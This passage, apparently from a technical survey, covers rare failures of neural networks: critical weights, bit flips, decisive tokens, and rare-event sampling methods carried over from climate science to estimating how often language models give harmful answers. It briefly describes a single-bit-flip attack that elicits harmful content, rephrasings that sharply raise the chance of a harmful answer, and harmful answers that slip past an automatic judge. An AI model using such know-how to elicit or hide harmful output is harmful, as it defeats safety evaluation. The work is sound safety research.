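With 1,000 dimensions and ten active features, the probability of an error of ½ is below one in 250,000. With 40 active features, the bound rises to about 4%. These bounds apply when the directions are random and independent of which features are active. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, and if two features overlapped by ½, one of them could cause an error of ½ on its own.

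*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves an error bound for a network that also computes with its features. The features are yes-or-no values, at most s of them active at once, and the network must detect every pair that is active together. Each of its d neurons receives a random subset of the m features, and the network detects a pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons that receive both members. For fixed s and large m, the error is at most of order (log m)⁴/√d for all but a negligible fraction of random wirings.

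This bound covers every input, however rare, with at most s active features. Within the model, interference can therefore cause a failure only when unusually many features are active together. Hänni and colleagues contrast their standard with an earlier one that requires only a small average error. A network could meet the earlier standard while making large errors on a few inputs.

A network can also avoid interference. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of such tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They construct a network that comes close to this limit and makes no errors, again if few features are active at a time.

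### When averaging protects a network

*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy case that shows both routes to failure. Each neuron fails independently with a small probability p. The variance of the output's error is about p/n if the output averages n neurons, but about p if it depends on only one neuron, however many the network has.

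They also bound the probability that failures remove at least a share α of a neuron's total incoming weight:

exp(−n q D(α‖p))

D is the relative entropy between two coins with these probabilities, as in Sanov's theorem, and q measures how balanced the weights are. The smallest weight must be at least q times the largest. For a thousand equal weights with p = 0.001, the chance of losing 1% of the total is below one in a million. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the upper bound rises to 24%. If a single weight makes up 1% of the total, the true probability is at least 0.001, because losing that weight is enough.

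### Critical weights and activations

Trained language models are badly unbalanced in this sense. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight can destroy a model's ability to produce text. The deletion raised perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, by a factor of about 1,000.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models and confirmed the result. Setting one weight to zero in Mistral-7B cut its score on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is close to guessing. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but they also chose the weights differently in the second group, which may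 explain the difference. One of the weights that had no effect was larger than any weight in a model that collapsed, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

Other work suggests the second group has critical parts too. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ranked neurons by their sensitivity to input noise and switched them off in that order until the model collapsed. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) studied activations that exceed 100 and are at least a thousand times the median. Both papers included Llama-3.2-1B, one of the models Subramanian and colleagues found unaffected.

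| Model | Change | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | two largest weights set to zero | 11.96 | 11.96 | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | four neurons switched off | 17.74 | 1.58 million | Qin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | massive activations set to zero | 9.07 | 6,249 | Owen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | massive activations set to their mean | 9.07 | 9.07 | Owen and colleagues |
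| Phi-4 | massive activations set to zero | 6.08 | 6.23 | Owen and colleagues |

The fourth row matters most for the question of rare failures. Replacing the massive activations with their average does no harm, so they are nearly the same for every input. A large constant is not a large deviation. Removing it wrecks the model, but its presence cannot explain why the model fails on one ordinary prompt and succeeds on the next. (Perplexity is itself an average, so a few inputs on which these activations do vary could go unnoticed.)

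The mechanism that switches on massive activations is a better candidate for a jump. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a token develops these activations when a single channel passes a threshold. The channel has a fixed position in each of six models. If an unusual input pushed this channel past its threshold on the wrong token, the resulting failure would have one large contributor.

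The results of Qin and colleagues also show that it can be unclear which neuron contributed most to a failure. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France and switched off three neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 74% with one neuron off, 46% with two and 0.0005% with all three. In that order, the third neuron accounts for 96% of the fall in log probability over the last two steps. In a different order, another neuron might account for the largest share, since the collapse may require all three to be off.

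The number of neurons needed to break a model is more informative. In the Llama 3 family, it rose only from four in the model with 1 billion parameters to seven in the model with 70 billion. If the models relied on many small contributions, one would expect the number to grow roughly in proportion to model size. But Qin and colleagues searched for these neurons deliberately, so their counts do not give the probability of an accidental failure.

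### Bit flips

Cosmic rays and ageing chips occasionally flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the top bit of the exponent changes a number by a factor of 65,536, while flipping the last bit hardly changes it.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected single random flips into three models on thirteen tasks. Accuracy averaged over the models fell by at most about five points on any task. This average could hide a few severely damaging flips among many harmless ones, and the next experiment suggests that it does.

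Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, flipped bits at random in OPT-125M, a small language model with its weights stored as 8-bit integers. At their error rate, a model of this size has roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Most of the 500 trials left perplexity near normal, but in 26 it rose above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. For representative collapses, they narrowed down the set of flipped bits, then flipped the remaining candidates one at a time and found single bits that could cause a collapse alone.

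Of these experiments, this one is closest to the largest-share test, and it favours one large deviation. It shows that one flip is sufficient. Showing that this flip was also necessary would require replaying all the others without it.

The flips they traced all affected weights that multiply the same activation, channel 706, which reached about 6 while most of its neighbours stayed below 0.2. The output error from a flipped weight is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so the same flip caused about thirty times as much error in channel 706 as it would at an activation of 0.2.

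The remedy was to rotate the activations and apply the matching rotation to the weights, which leaves the network's calculation unchanged apart from rounding. If a rotation spreads a value of 6 evenly over 768 channels, each receives about 0.22. After a rotation of this kind, 1,000 random trials on each tested model produced no collapses, and reproducing one of the old single-bit failures took thousands of flips. The same function can therefore fail through one large deviation or many small ones, depending on how the hardware stores it.

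When several faults occur together, they seem to act mostly independently. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), 21.7% of runs behaved abnormally after one fault and 85.6% after eight. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of making a run abnormal, eight faults would do so 85.9% of the time. This match suggests independence but doesn't prove it, because the figures are averages over several models and include crashes. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that an attacker can make a model produce harmful content by flipping one chosen bit, rather than relying on chance.

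### Decisive tokens

Most failures of language models involve no fault in the hardware. The weights are intact, and chance enters through the tokens. Here the largest share has an exact definition. Let p₀ be the probability of failure before the model writes anything and pₜ the probability after t tokens. In a run of T tokens that ends in failure, the last probability is 1, so

ln(1/p₀) = ln(p₁/p₀) + ln(p₂/p₁) + … + ln(p_T/p_{T−1})

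and each token has its own term. Suppose p₀ is one in a million. If one token raises the probability to one half, its share is 95%. If twenty tokens each double it, each has a share of 5%. (Tokens that make failure less likely have negative terms, so a single share can exceed 100%.)

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured something similar for GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model. They took one answer and sampled new continuations from each token in it. On one question about film actors, the correct name, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely answer until the 34th token. After that token, the model almost always answered Mia Sara, which was wrong. The tokens where answers diverged included punctuation marks and spaces.

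Random noise can look like a fork when there are few samples, so *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) used 200 continuations at each position for 100 multiple-choice questions. The probabilities of the answers were mostly flat or drifted slowly, with occasional sharp changes. In 35 questions, a single step shifted at least 15 percentage points of probability between answers, and in 21 of those the shift was at least 20. This supports one large deviation as the explanation when the answer is uncertain. In many of the remaining questions, one answer may have had most of the probability from the start, so they are not evidence for many small deviations.

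Two hundred continuations also cannot measure a probability much below 1%, so these experiments concern ordinary uncertainty and not one-in-a-million failures.

Finding decisive tokens without resampling is harder. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) identifies "critical tokens", which it defines as tokens where the model was unusually uncertain and where a mistake was always followed by a wrong answer. Because uncertainty is part of the definition, this does not show that decisive tokens are usually uncertain. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) finds almost no correlation between a model's uncertainty about a token and how much its reasoning suffers when researchers block that token. A monitor that checks only uncertain tokens could therefore miss important ones.

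A wrong answer can diverge from a right one at a token that looks trivial. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) examines three arithmetic problems in which a small Llama model's preferred next token was a common one, such as a comma, and the text that followed left out part of the problem. When the researchers weakened the model's general preference for common words, it chose a different token at that point and reached the right answer. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, and the change affected the whole model, so they do not prove that the common token caused the error.

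### Errors over long tasks

An AI agent may take thousands of steps to finish a task. The simplest model gives every step the same chance e of a fatal error, so the agent completes T steps with probability (1 − e)ᵀ. Alternatively, nearly all the risk may lie in a few early decisions, such as misreading the request. Both models can fit the same success rate at one length and still disagree everywhere else:

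| Steps in the task | Success if each step has a 0.1% risk | Success if all the risk lies in the first ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 37% |

If every error is fatal, each failed run has a single cause, even when the error rate is constant. The largest share is near 100% in both columns, and only the timing differs. Small deviations would accumulate only if errors each did slight damage and the agent failed to correct them.

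Success rates alone cannot show whether early errors were decisive. If 63% of tasks were too hard for the agent and the rest were easy, the results could match the last column without any decisive early error. Repeated runs of the same task would distinguish these two explanations.

Some evidence suggests that early errors are worse. In the code-writing task HumanEval, Huang and colleagues found that a computing fault during the first token lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 38.5%, while a fault at a random later step lowered it only to 42.0%. Some of the later faults probably occurred after the model had finished its program, which exaggerates the difference. The faults were also artificial and the answers short, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

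### What an explanation can leave out

An explanation of a network usually keeps the parts that matter most on average. The route to failure determines which omissions are dangerous.

Suppose an output is the sum of many small independent terms that follow bell curves, and an explanation keeps 90% of the variance. It underestimates the probability of a six-standard-deviation output about eightfold, and of a ten-standard-deviation output about 270-fold. Replacing the missing terms with random noise of the right variance would correct these estimates, but an adversary could still push all the missing terms in the same direction. Protecting against that requires a limit on the sum of their absolute sizes.

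Suppose the output has an ordinary part with a standard deviation of 1, plus a feature that adds 100 on one input in a million. An explanation without this feature keeps 99% of the variance, which is a better score than before. But under this explanation, the chance of an output above 10 is about 10⁻²³, when the true chance is one in a million. Adding noise with the missing variance does not correct this, because the explanation must include the feature itself and how often it occurs.

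### Which terms are literal

Large deviation theory applies literally when we can specify what is random and which quantity grows. Papagiannouli and colleagues proved theorems for networks with random weights and growing width, and the fault bound of El-Mhamdi and colleagues covers a growing number of neurons that fail independently. A deployed language model, however, has fixed weights and a fixed size, and nobody knows the distribution of its future prompts. Calling one of its failures a single big jump therefore describes the failure's shape but not its probability.

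"Phase transition" is also an analogy, which Qin and colleagues use for the sudden collapse after the last critical neuron. In physics, a sharp transition appears only in the limit of a very large system, but a handful of neurons is enough to cause this collapse.

None of these experiments applied the largest-share test to harmful outputs. They measured perplexity, accuracy or the choice between exam answers, and the bit-flip experiment that produced harmful text started with a chosen bit instead of a failure to trace back to its cause. One could run the test by taking a prompt that occasionally produces a harmful answer, estimating the probability of harm after each token of a harmful run, and finding the largest change. The failures would have to come from ordinary sampling, because the changes an attack allows can favour one route to failure.

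## Simulations steered toward rare events, from heat waves to language models

Researchers need examples of a language model's harmful answers to trace them back to the tokens that caused them, and ordinary sampling may produce too few. Climate scientists have the same problem with a thousand-year heat wave, because a simulation has to run for about ten times the average wait between events to measure how often they occur. One solution is to change the simulation so that the event becomes common, then correct the count for the change.

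### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of an outcome x in the real system, and let A be the rare event. Instead of drawing from p, one draws N outcomes from another distribution q, called the proposal, and computes

P(A) ≈ (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1_A(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here 1_A(x) is 1 if x belongs to the event A and 0 otherwise. If the proposal q makes an outcome a thousand times too common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every outcome in A.

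How much the estimate scatters depends heavily on q. Its squared relative error is

(1/N) × {E_q[w² 1_A]/P(A)² − 1}

where E_q is the expected value under the proposal. With q = p, this is close to 1/(N P(A)), the rule for direct sampling. The best possible proposal draws only outcomes in A, in proportion to p. Every weight then equals P(A), and a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because calculating its weights requires the probability one is trying to find.

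Tilting often comes close enough. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁶³ runs to estimate, to within ten per cent, the chance of at least 90% heads in a thousand tosses of a fair coin. Tilting the coin so that it lands heads 90% of the time reduces this to about 1,800 runs.

Tilting too far ruins the estimate. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time produces the event in almost every run, but those runs have about 990 heads, and nearly all of the event's probability lies close to 900. A thousand runs with this coin would give an estimate more than ninety orders of magnitude too small. An error bar calculated from the same runs would be about as large as the estimate, so it would not reveal the gap.

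### Splitting and cloning

A proposal is often hard to construct by hand for a system that changes over time. Splitting avoids this by running the system normally and copying the promising runs. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described an early version in 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier.

Suppose a one-in-a-million event takes six stages, and a run has a one-in-ten chance of completing each stage it reaches. The simulation starts 5,400 runs, keeps the 540 or so that complete the first stage, copies them until there are 5,400 again, and repeats this for each later stage. The estimated probability is the product of the six observed success rates. In the ideal case, these 32,400 partial runs give the probability to within ten per cent, while direct sampling would take 100 million complete runs for the same accuracy.

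In the ideal case, every run that completes a stage has the same chance of completing the next. If a few runs are much more likely to succeed than the rest and the sample contains none of them, the estimate will be too low.

### Heat waves in a climate model

In *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (2017), Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet were the first to use such an algorithm for extreme events in a climate model. They ran PlaSim, a fairly simple model of the atmosphere with about 100,000 variables, in permanent mid-July conditions. They studied unusually high temperatures, averaged over Western Europe and over 90 days.

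They ran 512 copies of the atmosphere side by side. Every eight days, roughly as long as a warm or cold spell over Europe lasts in the model, the algorithm gave each copy a weight proportional to

exp(k × warmth accumulated over the eight days)

and scaled the weights so that they averaged one. A copy with weight 2.3 continued as two copies, or as three with probability 0.3. A copy with weight 0.4 continued with probability 0.4 and otherwise stopped. A few random additions or removals kept the total at 512. Each new copy also received a tiny random change in surface pressure, which the chaotic weather soon amplified, so copies of the same run drifted apart.

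By the end, this selection had multiplied the probability of each complete history by a factor proportional to exp(k × total warmth). The researchers traced each surviving copy back through its ancestors to get its complete history, then divided out the factor to recover the original probabilities.

Each experiment simulated about 182 years of weather. Six of them, about 1,100 years in total, produced estimates of return times (average waits between events) of up to one million to ten million years. An ordinary 1,000-year run contained one 90-day heat wave more than 2°C above normal, while the experiment with the strongest selection contained several hundred. Many of those share ancestors, so they provide less information than the same number of independent heat waves would.

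The two methods agreed for return times between 10 and 300 years. For longer return times, the ordinary run was too short to check the algorithm, so the team also tested it on the particle on a spring, which needs so little computation that it can be simulated directly for a very long time. The algorithm's results matched those of the direct simulation up to return times of about 50 million time units, with 1/160 of the computation.

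In the simulated histories of such summers, the jet stream settled into a pattern of three large waves around the hemisphere, which brought warmth to Europe, North America and South-East Asia and cold to Russia and Greenland. European temperatures still rose and fell by 5 to 10 degrees over days and weeks, but around a higher average. Ragone and colleagues caution that this pattern may depend on the model.

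The algorithm came from large deviation theory, but the theory did not provide a usable rate function in this case. According to *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019), a season is too short for the probability of an average temperature to reach its limiting exponential form. The algorithm still works because its correction does not depend on that limit.

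### Guiding the simulation with a neural network

Copying the simulation runs that are currently hottest works for studying a hot season, because the warmth accumulates, but it works badly for a single hot week a month ahead, because today's temperature hardly predicts that week's.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, replaced the current temperature with a forecast. They trained an emulator, a neural network that imitates a slower simulation, on 100 years of PlaSim weather. At each selection step, the emulator forecast the target week from the present state of every run, and the algorithm copied the runs with the hottest forecasts. PlaSim itself still produced all the weather. The team then compared several methods on week-long heat waves over France and the American Midwest:

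| Method | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim, direct sampling | 50,000 | used as the true answer |
| PlaSim, direct sampling | 400 | accurate up to return times of about 50 years |
| PlaSim, copying the currently hottest runs | 400 | levels off beyond about 100 years |
| PlaSim, copying the runs with the hottest forecasts | 400 | accurate up to 50,000 years |
| Emulator alone | 50,000 | wrong even for events expected once a decade |
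| Statistical curve fitted to PlaSim's extremes | 400 | range includes the true answer but is up to four times as wide |

For events expected once in 10,000 years, the guided method was generally more than a hundred times as efficient as direct sampling. The exception was the precision of the probabilities for France, where the gain peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

Steering clearly fails in the third row. The curve flattens because the selection discarded the runs that lead to hotter heat waves, which makes it look as if heat waves had an upper limit. Lancelin and colleagues could see the error only because PlaSim takes little enough computation to run 50,000 times. With a more detailed climate model, nobody would have the larger figure in the second column for comparison.

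The emulator simulated poorly, but its forecasts were still useful because they only decided which runs to copy. A mediocre forecast makes the method less efficient without biasing its average result, although a bad enough one would cause the problem in the third row again. All these comparisons are with PlaSim, so they do not show how often such heat waves occur in the real climate.

### Storms absent from the training data

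A neural network can simulate weather thousands of times faster than a physical model, but whether it can safely replace that model depends on how it behaves in conditions more extreme than any in its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing extremes from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but missing from the record.) The data covered global weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version of the model, they deleted every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. This took out a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version with a random quarter missing and the strong storms kept. They trained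 each version five times from different starting weights.

The researchers then made 5,100 forecasts with each version for 20 later Category 5 storms, whose central pressure falls below about 970 hPa. The control version predicted the storms' growth fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. A few of its forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

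The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather and weaker cyclones. The failure was therefore not visible in average scores, or in the forecasts themselves, which looked like ordinary predictions of a moderate storm.

The training data still included winter storms outside the tropics, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa. These examples did not help, probably because such storms get their energy in a different way. Strong cyclones from other oceans did help. When the team deleted strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the network still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. The network could therefore generalize from strong cyclones in one region to those in another, but it could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones.

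Newer work is more favourable to AI forecasts. Zhang and colleagues had reported that three AI models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors grew with the size of the record. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object that those models each gave a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 and 44 degrees are equally likely, the best single forecast, measured by squared error, is 40. Looking only at the days that reached 44 makes this sound forecast seem four degrees too low.

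*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares four AI systems that produce many possible forecasts with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather forecasting centre, ECMWF. The test covered land temperatures and winds in 2022 that broke local records going back to 1979. For heat and cold, the AI systems gave better probabilities at almost every forecast length and record size. Their lead on heat grew with the size of the record, partly because the physical model predicted extreme records too often. The AI systems also missed far fewer heat records than the physical model. For wind, their lead shrank as records became more extreme.

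The results for cyclones are mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) examined 178 storms. The best AI model predicted positions better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 2025 storms they scored, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. Training on more examples of cyclones seems to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that was trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database and predicts storm strength better than specialised regional models.

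The models in these studies had strong storms and severe heat in their training data, so none of the studies repeats the experiment of Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the July record in one place may be ordinary somewhere else, so the good results for local records don't contradict the failure Sun and colleagues found on a class of storm entirely missing from the training data.

### One output token and billions of inputs

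Steering a language model is easier in one respect than steering the weather, because the network gives the exact probability of every token it could produce. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a case where all the randomness is in the input. They took three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers, and fed them eight kinds of random token strings, such as English words or fragments of computer code. Each model always chose its top-scoring next token. The task was to estimate how often that token would be a particular one, when the true probability lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

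Researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs, too few in most cases for direct sampling to produce the event even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one estimates how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the target's score, then tilts each position's distribution separately. The other tilts the distribution of the whole input by exp(score/T), where T controls the strength of the tilt. It explores this distribution by changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only when they appear together.

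The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples. The first fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes. The second splits the network's final activations into the part along one chosen direction and everything else, and assumes that the two parts are independent. It can then pair the first part from any sample with the second part from any other, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The direction points to the most likely activation that would produce the target if activations followed a bell curve.

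Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. Converted into a typical factor by which an estimate is too high or too low, their averages are:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, each position tilted separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
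| Importance sampling, whole input tilted | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate method, but its typical error, a factor of five, is still large. Tilting each position separately became less accurate as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in deeper networks. The results also varied widely with the kind of input. In the four-layer model, the best method's typical error ranged from a factor of about 3 to more than 10.

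These figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods perform. Before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Someone estimating an unknown probability would not have those true probabilities to work from.

The bell curve was hardly better than a constant guess, as expected so far from typical behaviour. Recombining activations worked better with many more samples, but only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling, so the assumption of independence must be wrong.

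Wu and Hilton still favour more work on methods that don't search for examples. Their example is a network that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. No known search can find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Any method that has to find a trigger first would likewise miss a harmful behaviour whose trigger is as well hidden, which is one reason to try to calculate rare behaviour from a network's weights.

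### Sampling whole texts

Chemists developed transition path sampling to study reactions too rare to wait for. The method takes one complete history, keeps the part before a randomly chosen point, and generates a new ending from there. It then applies a rule to either accept the new history or keep the old one. Repeating this many times produces a sample of histories from a tilted distribution.

The method carries over easily to text. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied it to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories. Every text began with the same unfinished sentence about a rhinoceros in a forest, and the model added 100 tokens. To target texts with an unusual value of some score φ, they tilted the model's distribution by exp(−λφ). If the model itself writes the new endings, and all the texts have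 the same length, the chance of accepting a change is

min{1, exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))}

With negative λ, the algorithm always accepts a text with a higher score and sometimes accepts one with a lower score. The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance formula because the model generates the new ending.

The first score was a readability index, which estimates the age of reader a text suits. Since the model should write for children, a high value is a harmless stand-in for misbehaviour. The second score was the text's log probability. The team increased the tilt in ten steps in each direction and combined all the samples, properly weighted, into one distribution. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million texts directly, generating about as many tokens in total.

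The steered samples reached densities several orders of magnitude lower than the direct ones. The tails were strongly non-Gaussian, with extreme texts much more common than under a bell curve. Some estimates far out in the tails changed by nearly their own value when the team doubled the number of steps, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of estimates in that region.

The most extreme texts were repetitive rather than sophisticated. In one, the model introduced a friend called "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" dozens of times. The readability index rises with the average number of letters per word, so a single very long word can raise it sharply. In a text of 40 words, replacing a four-letter word with a 100-letter one raises the index by about 11, roughly the difference between a small child's book and a university text. The model also gave these texts fairly high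 probability, because once a repetition has begun, it is likely to continue.

This is useful to know, and Dorman and colleagues suggest a filter that limits repeated tokens. But someone who wanted to know how likely the model was to write for university students would have measured something else. A steered search moves toward high scores, whether they come from the behaviour the score was meant to capture or from a flaw in the score.

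The score also has to change gradually. If it is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, and nearly every answer scores 0, the algorithm cannot identify which harmless answers are closer to being harmful. The algorithm then needs a substitute score that rises before the failure occurs, much as the climate simulations needed a forecast.

Computation is less of an obstacle. The histograms took about a billion tokens, roughly what Google's systems processed every two seconds in late 2025. But larger models need more computation per token, and researchers would have to repeat the work for every prompt of interest.

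### Harmful answers from a shifted model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling, which takes less compute than direct sampling, to actual safety failures. As a benchmark, they drew 10,000 direct samples for each of 313 harmful requests.

The proposal was the same model with its internal activations shifted to make harmful answers more common. The team sampled answers from this shifted model, used an automatic judge to identify the harmful ones, and weighted each of those by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the shifted one. They also blended the two models' token probabilities so the proposal could still produce every answer the original could.

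As with the tilted coin, a shift that is too weak produces few harmful answers, and one that is too strong produces many that the original model would almost never write. The researchers chose the strength by testing combinations of settings on a tenth of the requests. With the chosen settings, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where these were rare.

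The saving made it practical to test how much the wording of a request matters. The team had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to try to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the riskiest rephrasing. A precise risk estimate for a single wording is therefore of little use without knowledge of how the risk varies across the wordings people will use.

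The agreement with direct sampling is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for probabilities well above one in 10,000, but weak evidence below that. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 would be included only if direct sampling happened to find a harmful answer, and the direct estimate would then be at least ten times too high. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and no direct check exists for those.

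A more serious danger is that the original model can fail in a way that the shifted model almost never does. Suppose the original model gives an openly harmful answer with probability one in a million, and hides the same information in a story with probability one in 10,000. Suppose the shifted model gives the open answer 30% of the time but tells the story only once in a billion samples. A thousand samples from the shifted model will contain about 300 open answers and almost certainly no story. The estimated risk will be one in a million, with an error bar of about 5%, when the true risk is about a hundred times higher.

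The formula is still right on average, but only because about one set of samples in a million would include the story, whose weight would push the estimated "probability" to 100. That is no protection in practice. Blending in more of the original model limits the weights, but it also brings back the need for as many samples as direct sampling. Trying several differently built proposals is a better safeguard, because if the estimate jumps when the proposal changes, something was missing. Even if the estimates all agree, the proposals may have missed the same outcomes.

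Long answers make the weights harder to control because an answer's weight is a product with one factor for every token. If the logarithm of each factor varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the number of samples needed would grow by a factor of about 55 for 100 tokens and about 3,000 for 200. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the number of samples needed would then be impractically large unless the proposal departed from the original at only a few points. Angell and colleagues suggest extending the method to reasoning models and long conversations, but they tested only single answers from models that do not reason first.

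The method also needs access to the model's weights, so in practice a closed model's developer would have to run it or give someone else access. It estimates the probability that the judge labels an answer harmful. If a capable model wrote harmful answers that the judge could not detect, the estimate would miss them even with a better proposal or more samples.

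## Forecasting rare failures at deployment from a small test

Importance sampling estimates the risk of one request at a time. A change of wording can raise that risk from one in a million to 19%, so a developer also needs to know the risk of the worst request among the many that users will send. Hydrologists have a similar problem when they use fifty years of flood records to plan a dike for the worst flood in a thousand years. Their main tool is extreme value theory, the study of the largest of many random draws.

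### The largest of many draws

Large deviation theory describes sums and averages, to which every draw contributes, while extreme value theory describes only the highest draw. If one draw is at most x with probability F(x), then all n independent draws are at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ, so for large n the distribution of the highest draw depends only on the far tail of F. The two theories overlap when tails are heavy, because a large sum is then usually due to its largest term.

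As n grows, the maximum has only three possible kinds of limiting distribution, once one shifts and rescales it suitably. This is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, and the three kinds are called Weibull, Gumbel and Fréchet. They correspond to very different growth:

| Distribution of one draw | Level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds | Level that one draw in 100,000 exceeds | Limit for the maximum |
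|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | Weibull |
| Bell curve | 3.1 | 4.3 | Gumbel |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 11.5 | Gumbel |
| Power law, P(X > x) = 1/x² | 32 | 316 | Fréchet |

For the exponential distribution, every tenfold increase in the number of draws raises the level by 2.3, so a straight line through the levels for 100 and 1,000 draws gives the correct level for 100,000. For the bell curve, the same procedure gives 4.6, but the correct level is 4.3.

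A single maximum is little to go on, so statisticians often use every draw above a high threshold u. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, under mild conditions,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ sets the scale and γ the shape. A positive γ gives a power law, zero an exponential tail, and a negative γ a tail with an upper limit.

Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, applied the threshold method to a network that prices stock options. They fitted the 270 largest errors in a test of 100,000 cases and checked the result against 100 such tests combined. The estimates were accurate for errors as rare as one in 10,000 and unreliable beyond that. A test of 100,000 cases contains about ten errors that rare, so the method worked only within the range of its data. They also note that a new case exceeds the largest of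 N tested errors with probability 1/(N + 1). So if deployment is a hundred times as large as the test, the chance that the worst case across both was in the test is about 1%.

### Anthropic's forecast

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used extreme value theory to forecast failures of language models. They started from each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that the query makes the model produce a given behaviour. This probability is informative even when no sampled answer shows the behaviour, because a query that produces it once in 10,000 tries is riskier than one that produces it once in a billion.

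They converted each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises without limit as p approaches 1. They then assumed that in the upper tail, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to rarer queries. In terms of the original probabilities, if one query in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), then −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n.

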